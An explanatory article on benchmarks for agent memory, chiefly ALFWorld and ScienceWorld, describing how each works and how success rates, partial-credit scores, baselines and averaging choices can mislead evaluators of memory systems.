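# Benchmarks for evaluating agent memory on household, science, dialogue and shopping tasks: what each measures and where they mislead

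## What a memory benchmark is meant to show

Agent memory is software that lets a language model carry information from one task or conversation to the next. The model cannot do this alone because its weights stay fixed after training and each new session starts with an empty prompt. Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that, without memory, relearns the layout of a codebase every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. Developers have proposed many memory systems, and researchers compare them by scoring agents on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks.

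An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment step by step, choosing each action after reading the last observation. The backbone model is the language model itself, as distinct from the memory system attached to it. An episode is one attempt at one task, from the opening instruction to success, failure or a step limit. Researchers choose the step limit, and it affects the scores. On the same household benchmark, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops the agent after 20 steps, while *Memory Tax* (2026) allows 50. The memory store holds the records that the agent writes and later retrieves. It sits outside the model's weights and can be anything from a plain text file to a graph database.

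### Writing, retrieving and acting

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of an instruction to put a washed apple in the fridge. The environment is a text simulation of a furnished room. Its first message lists the places the agent can go, such as drawers, a sink and a fridge, but the agent has to search them to find the apple. An agent might find the apple on the third try, put it straight into the fridge, see that the task has not ended, then take it out, wash it and put it back. The episode would still end in success, but several steps later than necessary.

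The memory system then saves a record, which may be the whole sequence of observations and commands or only a lesson such as "wash the object before carrying it to its destination".

Later the agent receives a new task, to put a clean mug on a shelf. In most designs, the system searches the store for records of similar tasks. *ExpeL* (Zhao et al., 2023) describes an agent that collects its own successes and failures and reuses them. In the tested version, the software converts task descriptions into numerical vectors, compares them, and copies up to two past successes into the prompt for a household task. The model then reads the instruction, the retrieved records and the latest observation, and issues a command. When the episode ends, the system can add the outcome to the store.

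Du expresses the cycle in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent has an input *x*, a goal *g* and a memory store *M*. The function *R* retrieves records from the store, and the model *π* picks an action *a*. The environment returns feedback *o* and perhaps a reward *r*. The function *U* then updates the store, for example by adding, merging or deleting records or settling a contradiction.

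The equations show an evaluator where things can go wrong. The lesson about washing may never have entered the store, the search may fail to return it, or the model may receive it and still put the dirty mug on the shelf. The success rate, which is the share of tasks completed in full, doesn't distinguish between these failures. The equations also form a loop, since actions affect what enters the store and the store affects later actions. Du warns that a single bad write can spoil many later steps. An evaluator can break the loop by filling the store beforehand and freezing it, which researchers call the offline setting. In the online setting, the store keeps changing during the test, so the order of the tasks can affect the results.

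### Kinds of memory

Within-episode memory means keeping track of what has happened during the current task. In the apple example, it stops the agent from opening the same empty drawer twice. Often this needs no separate store, because the steps so far fit in the prompt.

Fact memory means recalling particular facts stated in earlier sessions. A scheduling assistant that asks for the user's birthday in March and again in June lacks it. Experience memory means using what was learned on earlier tasks to do a new one better, as when the trouble with the apple saves steps with the mug. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), which is about conversational assistants, distinguishes experience memory, which supports planning and exploration, from fact memory, which has to preserve fine-grained evidence about one user through a long and complicated history. A system can be good at one and poor at the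 other. For example, a summary that keeps the gist of forty conversations may be an excellent source of strategy but omit the user's birthday.

Names for the three kinds of memory vary. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls them working, factual and experiential memory. Its definition of factual memory is somewhat broader than the one used here because it also includes facts about documents, codebases and other parts of the agent's surroundings.

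Experience comes in two forms, and the difference matters for testing. Raw experience is a stored record of the observations and actions in an earlier attempt. Condensed experience is a short lesson or summary drawn from earlier attempts. Zhao and colleagues print samples of both from a question-answering task. The raw sample contains a question about which of two men died first, the agent's two searches, the text each search returned and the final answer. One of the condensed samples is general advice to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous, to avoid confusing people with similar names.

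Condensing experience requires an extra writing step. In *ExpeL*, a language model reads pairs of attempts at the same task, one failed and one successful, and revises a running list of lessons after each pair. It then revises the list further as it goes through the successes in batches. The list takes up far less of the prompt than full records do and may apply to tasks that look quite different. However, condensing loses detail. Du describes how repeated summarising tends to remove the rare instruction that mattered, such as a warning never to call the production database directly.

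A few systems store experience as executable code, which Hu and colleagues class separately as skills. This code doesn't fit neatly into either form, and a test designed for text lessons will need changes to evaluate it.

### What the four benchmarks were built for

In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in simulated rooms by typing commands. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary-school science experiments in a text simulation, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. In LoCoMo, it answers questions about what the speakers said in very long conversations, spread over as many as 35 sessions. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that matches a written request.

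Only LoCoMo began as a memory test. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, say its purpose is to measure long-term memory in models, and its questions mainly test memory for facts. The other three had different aims. Shridhar and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent that learns a chore in text can then do it in a visual simulator with a robot's low-level movements. Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, suspected that models which did well on science exams were retrieving answers they had seen in similar form, so they built an environment where the model had to run the experiment. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, wanted to test language understanding and decision making on realistic web pages.

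These three benchmarks require memory within an episode. An agent in ALFWorld sees only its current location, so Shridhar and colleagues gave their agent two ways to keep track of history: an internal state passed from step to step and a queue of the most recent distinct observations. Yao and colleagues list "long-term memory for comparing items or backtracking" among WebShop's four research challenges. The phrase can mislead readers who know the memory literature, because the comparing and backtracking both happen within one shopping trip and require nothing from earlier trips.

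These benchmarks became tests of experience memory when later researchers changed how they ran them. *Memory Tax* describes the usual protocol, in which the agent gathers experience on the training or development tasks and researchers then score it on the separate test tasks. The benchmarks already had this split, but it was meant to check whether trained models generalise. Wang and colleagues deliberately reserved some substances, animals and plants in ScienceWorld for the development and test tasks. ALFWorld reuses some of its training rooms for evaluation but moves the objects around. The experience that helps on the test tasks is therefore mostly method, such as how to build a circuit or when to wash the apple, and a record of where a particular object was last time may be useless or even harmful.

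The borrowed protocol also doesn't guarantee that an agent needs past experience to solve the tasks, so a strong backbone model may solve them with an empty memory store. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) make the related complaint that agent benchmarks in general concentrate on reasoning, planning and execution and don't evaluate memory enough.

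### What a score can support

Imagine that an agent completes 70% of a set of household tasks without a memory store and 80% with one. People could cite that result in support of any of four claims, here from weakest to strongest:

1. The system scores higher with memory.
2. The memory caused the rise.
3. The agent acted on the content of the memory.
4. The agent does so reliably, including when memories are old or wrong.

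The order reflects how much an evaluator has to rule out. It is not a strict logical chain. Evidence that an agent uses its memory does not show that the memory helps, because the agent can act on what it retrieved and do worse as a result. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that an agent completed without stored lessons but failed with them. In some of those failures, the agent had rigidly followed a lesson that did not fit the page.

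To show that an agent scores higher with memory, an evaluator needs a no-memory baseline, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with the same backbone model and step limit but retrieves nothing from a memory store. Memory doesn't always raise the score. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compared memory methods on five benchmarks, with two different models carrying out the tasks, and several methods scored below the no-memory agent on some benchmarks. The commonly used ALFWorld test set has only 134 tasks, so a difference of ten percentage points is about 13 tasks. The standard error of the difference is roughly five points if the two runs are independent, so one run with memory and one without provide only weak evidence of an improvement.

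On questions about past conversations, a no-memory baseline is easy to beat, because an agent that never saw the conversation can mostly only guess. A full-context baseline, which gives the same model the whole history in its prompt instead of a memory system, is a more informative comparison. If this baseline scores as well as the memory system, the memory system may still save money, but it has not improved recall.

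Showing that the memory caused the rise takes more control, because a memory system usually comes with other changes. It may add worked examples, a longer prompt, more calls to the model or extra attempts at a task, any of which could raise the score even if the agent remembered nothing. The evaluator has to give the baseline agent the same extras, or remove them from both agents, so that the retrieved memories are the only difference. It also helps to compare the two agents task by task, because the net change can hide new failures. A net rise of 13 tasks could mean 13 new successes and no new failures, or 30 new successes and 17 new failures.

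Even a clean causal result doesn't show which part of the memory affected the score. When a command fails, ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens", which gives the agent no hint about what was wrong. A retrieved record of any successful chore would show the agent how to word its commands, and that alone might raise the score, even if the record had nothing to do with washing mugs. To support the claim that the agent acted on the record's content, the evaluator has to change only that content and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Zhao and colleagues define "experience faithfulness" as the causal dependence of an agent's decisions on the experience it receives, and they found it far more consistently for raw experience than for condensed lessons.

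Agents can also fail to act on a correct fact that is already in their prompt. In a pilot of 9,940 episodes, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that this happened at rates between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the memory system. The pilot used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model well behind current ones, so the exact rates may not carry over. Retrieving a fact and using it are still separate achievements, and an evaluator has to measure both.

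Reliability is separate from content use and partly conflicts with it. An agent that follows every retrieved record would pass a test of content use perfectly, but it would also look for an apple in the drawer where it was last week, even if the apple had since been moved. An agent that notices a corrupted record and sets it aside will behave just as it did before the corruption, so a test that measures only changes in behaviour will score it as ignoring its memory. The evaluator therefore needs cases in which the right action is known in advance and the memory is correct in some, outdated in others and plainly wrong in the rest. Reliability is how often the agent does the right thing in each condition, measured over enough tasks and repeated runs to expose occasional failures.

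*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that text memories can become stale, redundant or mutually inconsistent, and that large collections are hard to check. Du warns that stale recall can be worse than none. Hu, Wang and McAuley treat selective forgetting as a separate competence, in which the agent revises or discards what it stored when a later statement contradicts it. In their assessment, LoCoMo does not adequately test this, so an agent could score high on it while recalling a user's old address and never registering the new one.

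## Household tasks: ALFWorld

ALFWorld is a collection of text games, each set in one furnished room with one chore as its goal, such as putting a clean cloth in the bathtub.

### How a simulated room becomes a text game

Shridhar and colleagues based ALFWorld on ALFRED, an earlier dataset of household tasks in a 3D simulator called THOR. An ALFRED agent sees the room through a camera and moves in small increments, such as one step ahead or a turn to the left. ALFRED also supplies written directions for each stage of a task, but the researchers withheld these and gave the agent only the goal. They also left out tasks that involve slicing food or carrying things in a bowl.

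The text version of ALFWorld describes each scene in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a notation for the facts that hold in a world and how actions change them. For example, if the agent is standing next to a closed microwave with a mug inside, PDDL represents this as four facts: the agent is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. The command to open the microwave replaces "closed" with "open". TextWorld, an engine for text games, updates the facts and uses them to fill in sentence templates that tell the agent what it sees.

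The text version is much simpler than the simulator. One command to heat a mug replaces a series of robot movements. The text engine also ignores size, so a large pot fits in the microwave.

### Tasks, commands and splits

There are six types of task. The table shows how many of each type fall into the training set and the two test sets.

| Task type | What the agent must do | Training | Seen | Unseen |
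|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | Find an object and put it in the named place | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | Hold an object and switch on a lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | Wash an object in a sink or basin, then put it away | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | Heat an object in the microwave, then put it away | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | Cool an object in the fridge, then put it away | 533 | 25 | 21 |
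| Pick Two & Place | Put two objects of one kind in the same place | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The agent can go to a place, open or close it, take an object from it and put an object in or on it. It can heat, cool or clean an object with the right appliance, and switch on a lamp with "use". It can also get a description of an object or a list of what it is carrying. Objects are numbered because a room may contain several of the same kind. The wording of commands varies between setups. In the original transcripts the agent types "put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1", whereas *MemCompiler* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "move a to b". An agent that relies on a record saved in one setup could therefore use a command that fails in another.

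Scoring is all or nothing. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), for example, an episode earns 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it reaches the step limit first. ALFRED also has a partial-credit score, which gives an agent a third of the marks for putting a cold potato on the countertop when the task was to put a hot one there. Shridhar and colleagues report the partial-credit score only for the visual simulator.

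"Seen" and "unseen" refer to rooms. A seen task repeats a combination of chore, object, destination and room from training, but the objects are in different positions and their number may differ. An unseen task always takes place in a room that was absent from training, with different furniture and layout. All six chores appear in both test sets, so an agent with experience from the training tasks has already met every kind of chore in the test.

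The 134 tasks in the unseen set also take place in only four of the simulator's 120 rooms, while the training tasks cover 108, according to Ding and colleagues. By the simulator's numbering, the four are one kitchen, one living room, one bedroom and one bathroom. Microwaves and fridges are in kitchens, so all 44 heating and cooling tasks must happen in the same room. An agent that keeps storing experience during the test will return to that kitchen dozens of times, and the room will no longer be new to it after the first few tasks.

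### One episode, step by step

Shridhar and colleagues print a transcript of a game with the goal "examine the alarmclock with the desklamp". The opening message lists 14 places in a bedroom: five shelves, three drawers, two side tables, a desk, a bed, a safe and a garbage can. It mentions neither an alarm clock nor a lamp. The agent wins in four commands:

1. It goes to the desk, and the game lists what is there, including two alarm clocks.
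2. It takes alarm clock 2.
3. It goes to side table 2, where there is a desk lamp and a third alarm clock.
4. It types "use desklamp 1", and the game replies "You won!"

The last command is not obvious from the instruction. The agent has to switch on the lamp while holding the clock, but ALFWorld also has an "examine" command, which only describes an object. An agent new to this task could stand beside the lamp repeating "examine alarmclock 2" until it reaches the step limit. One stored record of a successful attempt would prevent this.

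The agent also found what it needed quickly, trying the desk first and a side table second. Each drawer would have taken two commands, one to get there and one to open it.

### What carries over between episodes

Remembering that an alarm clock was on the desk is of little use later, because the game moves the objects. An agent can still reuse what it remembers about how to word commands, how to do each chore and where things tend to be.

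An agent needs to remember how to phrase commands only if it has to compose them. In *HeMeR* (2026), the agent chooses each action from a list of about 30 admissible commands, and the prompt in *MemHarness* (2026) also contains such a list. Without a list, phrasing can determine whether the agent succeeds, because the game gives the same "Nothing happens" response to malformed commands, impossible ones and ones that have no effect. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent tended to repeat failed commands. They let it try alternative phrasings after each failure, and when they removed this feature, its success rate in seen rooms fell from 40% to 19%. If a memory system helps an agent that composes its own commands, the evaluator should check whether it still helps when the agent gets a list.

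Procedures are the most useful thing to remember, because the same six recur throughout the test. *MemSkill* (2026) relies on this repetition when it trains its memory system, building memories from some records of a task type and testing them on others of the same type. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the details of the room from stored plans, so that "shelf 3" becomes "[shelf]" and the agent can reuse the plan for any task of that type. In their component test, a version with these plans completed 66.4% of the 134 tasks and a version without them completed 64.9%, a difference of two tasks.

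The same system includes a rule, written by the researchers, that requires the agent to finish with the first object before starting on the second in two-object tasks. The rule may well help, but a higher score because of it is not evidence that the agent learned from experience. A person could write all six procedures on half a page, and it would be worth giving that half-page to an agent without memory to see how much of the gain it reproduces.

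Learning where objects are likely to be probably matters less than it did in 2020. The original agent learned by trial and error to look for a knife in the kitchen drawers. Current language models have already learned such things from their training text, so stored experience can mostly add details peculiar to the simulator. Evaluators should also check whether furniture names in the prompt reveal positions. *HeMeR* prevents this by replacing raw names that contain coordinates with plain ones such as "desk_1".

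### Keeping track of the search

Within an episode, the agent has to remember where it has looked. One of the original transcripts is set in a living room with 21 drawers. Opening them all would take 42 commands, more than some researchers allow for the whole task.

In *RLiD* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, to play ALFWorld while seeing only its last two steps. In the failures they inspected, the agent mostly kept revisiting three or four places until it hit the 50-step limit, leaving unvisited cabinets closed. They added a program that lists the visited and unvisited places in the prompt. After 40 rounds of training, the agent with the list succeeded in 79.9% of tasks and the one without it in 52.2%, although the two evaluations presented the options in different orders. By the end of training, the figures were 97.8% and 91.8%.

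This improvement came from a record of the current episode, not from experience of earlier tasks. Any agent with the full history in its prompt could have had the same record. Many setups shorten that history. The *MemHarness* prompt, for example, includes only a set number of recent steps. If a memory system restores the missing steps and also retrieves old experience, readers can't tell from a higher score which of the two helped. Both agents in a comparison should therefore see the same amount of the current episode.

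### Where the scores mislead

In most memory studies, the ALFWorld agent only reads and writes text, although papers often call the environment embodied and the *MemHarness* prompt tells the model that it is operating in an embodied environment. The agent doesn't have to recognise a mug in an image or steer a robot arm towards it. When Shridhar and colleagues moved their agent from the text game to the visual simulator, its success rate fell from 40% to 19% in seen rooms and from 35% to 10% in unseen ones. Most of the loss came from vision and movement, since with perfect object recognition and navigation the agent scored 37% and 26%. The remaining gap comes from physical constraints that the text game leaves out, such as the size of objects. The agent also did worse with goals phrased by people instead of templates, scoring only 8% and 3% in the simulator. Current models are far better at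 all of this, but a high score in the text game doesn't show that an agent can handle images or physical movement.

The "unseen" label can also mislead people, since unseen tasks aren't always harder than seen ones. They were harder overall for the original agent, but when the researchers trained a separate agent for each of the six chores, three of those agents did better in unseen rooms. The agent for cooling tasks, for instance, scored 91% in unseen rooms and 76% in seen ones. The two sets also contain different mixtures of chores, so a gap between them may not be due to the rooms.

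*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) uses "unseen" differently. It divides 1,304 ALFWorld episodes so that two of the six chores and one of the four kinds of room appear only at test time. This requires harder generalisation than the standard split, so the scores are not comparable with results on that split. *XferAgent* (2026) pools the standard seen and unseen tasks into a single score over 274 tasks, which hides any difference between them.

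An average over the six chores can hide large differences between them. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reproduces earlier results in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from a prompt alone, completed 92.8% of the Pick & Place tasks but only 26.6% of the cooling tasks. A memory system that fixed only the cooling procedure would raise the average noticeably.

Step limits affect how much memory can raise the success rate. *HeMeR* stops the agent after 30 steps, as do Jiang and colleagues, while *Belief Memory* (2026) and Huo and colleagues allow 50. If a memory shortens a search from 35 steps to 25, it turns a failure into a success under the 30-step limit but doesn't change the success rate under the 50-step limit. Reporting the number of steps alongside the success rate would show the benefit in both cases.

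The software around the model can affect scores as much as the memory does. Jiang and colleagues ran the same models in three agent frameworks, the programs that pass messages between the model and the game. Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini scored 43.3% in one framework and 31.3% in another. Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 12.7% and 17.2%, although it did better than GPT-4.1-mini on the study's trivia questions. This suggests that some of the failures came more from the prompt or the command format than from the model's general ability. GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, scored between 67.9% and 71.6%. Although each figure comes from a single run, the spread is a good reason not to compare a memory system in one paper with a no-memory baseline in another.

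### What recent memory studies do with it

Studies also differ in how much experience they give the agent and when. *Belief Memory* fills its store with 3,000 expert records from the training tasks, about 500 for each task type, and retrieves up to 20 items for every observation. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) draws on only 180 training tasks, 30 of each type. *XferAgent* retrieves once, at the start of the episode. Jiang and colleagues test online, without first filling the store in a training phase, so their score mixes early tasks, when the store was nearly empty, with later ones.

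Ding and colleagues directly studied when to give an agent advice from memory. Most memory systems for household agents retrieve records at the start and leave them in the prompt until the end, so advice about finding a mug is still there when the agent is trying to use the microwave. The researchers compared four existing systems of this kind with their own, MemCompiler. G-Memory and A-Mem link their records in a graph, while Mem0 and LangMem keep a plain list and search it by similarity. MemCompiler adds a second model that follows the episode and decides at each step which advice, if any, to pass on. The table gives success rates on the 134 unseen tasks.

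| Memory system | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-3.5-27B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 61.2% | 70.9% | 92.5% |
| G-Memory | 67.2% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 90.3% |
| Mem0 | 12.7% | 62.7% | 76.1% | 91.0% |
| LangMem | 36.6% | 62.7% | 88.7% | 92.5% |
| A-Mem | 11.2% | 88.8% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| MemCompiler | 82.2% | 91.5% | not tested | not tested |

A-Mem was the best of the four existing systems with three of the models and the worst with the smallest one, where it cut the success rate by three quarters. A ranking of memory systems on ALFWorld therefore holds only for the backbone model it was measured with. Gemini-3-flash completed 92.5% of the tasks without memory, which left little room for improvement.

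In a further test with Qwen-2.5-14B, the researchers kept the stored records the same and changed only how the model received them. The model scored 46.3% with no memory, 35.0% with the records in the prompt from the start, and 82.2% with the second model choosing the advice. When the records stayed in the prompt from the start, the model's measured attention to them fell by 86.7% by the thirtieth step.

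The whole gain can't be credited to experience. The second model also keeps notes on the current episode, such as which subgoals are complete and where objects are. Without those notes in organised form, the score fell to 73.9%. The researchers had trained this model on guidance written by a stronger model and then on whether the agent succeeded, so it may have learned to coach the agent through the six chores without any records to draw on. The component tests don't include a trained second model with an empty store, the comparison needed to settle this.

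The choice of score can also change the conclusion. On ScienceWorld, putting the same records in the prompt from the start lowered the share of completed tasks from 31.1% to 27.9% but raised the partial-credit score from 45.3 to 52.7. The study's reported gains are also relative, so its "+77.6%" for Qwen-2.5-14B on ALFWorld is a rise of 36 percentage points.

### EmbodiedBench as a visual alternative

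Ding and colleagues also tested agents on two parts of EmbodiedBench, a benchmark in which the agent works from first-person images. EB-ALFRED uses the same family of household tasks as ALFWorld, while EB-Habitat has a simulated robot fetch and move objects in a different set of rooms. Commands are still high-level, such as "find a DiningTable" or "pick up the X", so the benchmark adds vision but not motor control. When an action fails, the agent learns why, so it doesn't have to guess as it does when ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens".

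The tasks fall into six groups, including common sense, spatial reasoning and long tasks. In the common-sense group, the instruction may describe what an object is for instead of naming it. The groups make it easier to see what a memory system changes. With GPT-5.2 on EB-ALFRED, A-Mem raised success on long tasks from 0% to 48% but lowered it on basic tasks from 60% to 52%.

EB-ALFRED also leaves more room for improvement. Gemini-3-flash completed 59% of its tasks without memory, and the four existing systems raised this to between 77.7% and 82.0%. On ALFWorld, the same systems changed the model's score by at most five points in either direction. Judging by ALFWorld alone, one would conclude that they hardly matter for a strong model. Weaker models again did badly with some of them. Qwen-2.5-VL-32B fell from 18% to 3% with A-Mem, but rose to 35.3% with MemCompiler.

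Part of the gain on EB-ALFRED may come from familiarity with the rooms. The researchers removed individual test tasks from the training set but did not separate training rooms from test rooms, so the memory store may contain records from the room where the agent is tested. On EB-Habitat, they tested with new rooms, kinds of object and phrasing. Memory helped Gemini-3-flash less there, with gains of 6 to 17 points over a baseline of 51%. The two environments also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of familiar rooms. Testing the same agent on EB-ALFRED with all records from the test rooms removed would isolate it.

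## Science experiments: ScienceWorld

Experiments in ScienceWorld take more steps than chores in ALFWorld, where one command heats a mug. To boil water in ScienceWorld, an agent typically has to fill a pot, put it on the stove, switch the stove on and wait.

### The simulator

The agent moves between ten locations: a kitchen, bathroom, living room, bedroom, hallway, workshop, art studio, greenhouse, foundry and the outdoors. The doors always connect them the same way, but their contents vary. The living room may have a bookcase with three books in one episode and no bookcase in the next. Wang and colleagues created about 200 types of object, including 23 animals, 11 plants, 25 substances and 13 electrical components.

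ScienceWorld has 25 actions, including everyday ones, such as opening a door or picking something up, and laboratory ones, such as mixing the contents of a container or connecting two electrical terminals. Combining these actions with the objects gives roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, most of them meaningless. The simulator can supply a list of the valid commands, which makes the tasks much easier, so an evaluator should report whether the agent received this list.

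Several programs, called engines, simulate what happens to the objects. In the heat engine, objects in the same container warm or cool each other at a rate that depends on their material. Each material has its own melting and boiling points. A wooden cupboard with something hot inside can catch fire and heat the rest of the kitchen. The electrical engine simulates simple circuits and gives every ordinary object two terminals, so a fork can replace a wire. A chemistry engine covers a fixed set of reactions, such as salt and water making salt water. Living things pass through life stages, and a plant dies if the agent doesn't water it. Other engines simulate inherited traits and blocks sliding down slopes.

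Many of these processes take longer for some substances than for others, which limits how far an agent can copy an old record word for word. For example, a substance with a high boiling point needs longer on the stove than water does.

### Tasks and variations

ScienceWorld's 30 tasks cover ten topics: changes of state, temperature measurement, circuits, friction, classification, mixtures, plant growth, life spans, life stages and genetics. Each task has between 10 and about 1,400 variations, for a total of 7,200. Variations differ in details such as the substance to boil, the agent's starting room and the objects present.

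ScienceWorld uses half of each task's variations for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. Every task appears in all three parts, though some substances, plants and animals appear only in development and testing. An agent that stores experience from training will therefore have boiled something before the test begins. For example, it may have a record of boiling orange juice and then have to boil lead.

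Some tasks end with a physical change that the simulator can check, such as a fruit ripening. In others, the agent answers a question by putting an object in one of two boxes. In most tasks the agent also has to "focus" on the relevant object first, to show that it is acting on purpose.

### Testing a metal fork

Wang and colleagues print a shortened transcript of an agent finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent should put the fork in a blue box if it conducts and in a green one if it doesn't.

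1. The agent goes to the kitchen, focuses on the fork and picks it up.
2. It carries the fork to the workshop, where there are a battery, wires, a switch and a red light bulb.
3. It joins the battery, wires, fork and bulb in a circuit, with commands such as "connect battery cathode to orange wire terminal 1".
4. It examines the bulb, which is on.
5. It moves the fork to the blue box.

The score rises in stages as the agent reaches the room with the fork, reaches the room with the components and completes the circuit. It passes through 0.5 and 0.7, and reaches 1.0 only when the agent gives its answer by putting the fork in the blue box. An agent can therefore earn most of the marks without answering.

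An agent can also give the right answer without doing the experiment. Any current language model can state that metal conducts electricity, so the agent could take the fork straight to the blue box. Wang and colleagues anticipated this and paired the task with another in which the object has a name like "unknown substance B" and randomly generated properties, so the agent has to build the circuit to find out whether the object conducts. ScienceWorld has similar pairs for melting points, friction and genetics.

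### What an agent can reuse

Because the building never changes, a stored map can reduce exploration. It helps much less if the evaluator enables "teleport", a command that takes the agent to any room in one step. This is one of five optional simplifications; another opens all the containers in advance. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) turned on every simplification and listed the ten rooms in the prompt, so a memory of the layout could add almost nothing.

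Agents can also reuse command syntax they have stored in memory. The wording for connecting terminals is hard to guess, but an agent can copy it from one record of a working circuit. As with ALFWorld, giving the agent a list of valid commands removes most of this advantage.

Experimental procedures are probably the most valuable thing to remember, since the same 30 recur in the test. If the store contains a record of the fork experiment, for example, the agent can test unknown substance B by repeating each step with the new name and then looking at the bulb. This is a good use of experience, but it doesn't show that the agent could have designed the experiment. To test that, an evaluator could delete all the conductivity records, keep those about ordinary circuits, and see whether the agent still puts the substance in a circuit.

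The paired tasks help separate memory from what the model already knew. An agent might succeed on the fork task by using a stored record, an experiment or general knowledge. With an unknown substance, general knowledge can still help the agent plan the experiment but can't supply the answer. The 2022 agents were too weak to show this difference, because they struggled even to find their way around. For a current agent, it would be worth reporting the effect of memory separately for the two halves of each pair. The unknown substances can also mislead systems that save facts, because a note that "unknown substance B conducts electricity" may be false the next time the name appears.

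### Knowing where things are

Kumar and colleagues observe that the objects a task requires appear in far fewer places in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld. Orange juice, for example, is always in the kitchen. Remembering that stays useful in later episodes, unlike remembering an object's position in ALFWorld.

They tested whether an agent does better if it can look up where an unseen object might be. They wrote a program that stores the probability that an object is in each room, starting from the game's own placement rules, and rules out rooms as the agent searches them. The agent can query it without using up a step. For comparison, other agents had a version that reported only what they had already seen in the current episode. In tests on both benchmarks with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, this simpler version helped in some settings, but the version with probabilities consistently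 did better.

The researchers took the placement rules from the game, so that result doesn't show that experience memory works. A memory system would have to learn the rules from earlier episodes, and the study doesn't test whether one could. The agents without the program had a worked example for the type of task in their prompts, based on the simulator's own solutions, so a memory system that supplies procedures would have little to add. Sonnet 4.6, which stronger models have since overtaken, came close to the maximum score on ScienceWorld without the program, and the program only made it slightly quicker.

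In a further experiment, on ALFWorld, the researchers made objects much more likely to be in some places than in others. Some agents could look up the possible places, while others could also see how likely each one was. The two groups had similar scores at the step limit, but the agents with the probabilities finished more tasks early.

### How to read the score

A ScienceWorld score runs from 0 to 1. The agent earns marks for a few required goals, such as turning ice into water, and for between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as switching on the stove. Because the score gives partial credit, it can be high when the agent has achieved little. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao et al., 2026) includes a run in which the agent must find a living thing and put it in an orange box in the kitchen. Looking around outside brings the score to 0.08, and focusing on a blue jay's egg raises it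 to 0.58. Picking up the egg, walking to the kitchen and using the box earn the rest. An average of 0.58 on this task could mean that the agent completed 58% of its attempts and scored nothing on the others, or that it stopped after the second command every time.

An agent can also earn points on some tasks by chance. Wang and colleagues tested an agent that chose valid commands at random. It averaged 0.63 on finding a non-living thing, because almost any object counts, and no more than 0.07 on any other task.

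The optional subgoals reward the steps of the standard solution. An agent can also boil water over a campfire, but it then gets no marks for switching on the stove, so an unfinished attempt can score less than an equally advanced one that uses the stove. The simulator's demonstrations also use standard solutions, so if a memory system learns from them, its partial-credit score may rise partly because the agent takes the steps that earn marks. The success rate is a useful check because the two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did in the MemCompiler study.

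The method of averaging matters as well, because the number of variations differs so much between tasks. In the list that Wang and colleagues published with the code, boiling has 30 variations and testing the conductivity of a named object has 900. Suppose that an evaluation consists of these two tasks, and that memory greatly improves boiling but slightly harms the conductivity tests:

| | Boiling (30) | Conductivity (900) | Average over variations | Average over task types |
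|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 6 completed (20%) | 540 completed (60%) | 546 of 930 (58.7%) | 40% |
| With memory | 24 completed (80%) | 522 completed (58%) | 546 of 930 (58.7%) | 69% |

Memory adds 29 percentage points when scores are averaged over task types, but makes no difference when they are averaged over variations. Wang and colleagues average over the 30 task types. If an evaluator weights every variation equally, one friction task accounts for 19% of the result and one life-stage task for about 0.1%. The drawback of averaging over types is that scores for tasks with few variations are noisy. The test set has only about eight boiling variations, so a single lucky run changes the boiling score by 12 points. It is safest to choose the averaging method in advance and publish the results for each task type.

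### When past successes do harm

Liang and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent its past experience. These included putting raw records of earlier attempts in the prompt, ExpeL, and TRAD, which retrieves individual steps from expert demonstrations. In their own system, MCMA, a second model rewrites the records as structured advice. It learned to do this from which advice led to quick successes. The table gives the average partial-credit scores, out of 100, on ScienceWorld's 1,819 test tasks.

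| Memory | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 43.7 |
| Raw records | 17.6 | 41.7 |
| TRAD | 27.4 | 42.0 |
| ExpeL | 23.1 | 43.8 |
| MCMA | 29.2 | 48.6 |

On ScienceWorld, raw records lowered both models' scores by about two points, but on ALFWorld the same method raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in unseen rooms from 56% to 72%. A good result on household tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how a memory system will perform on science tasks.

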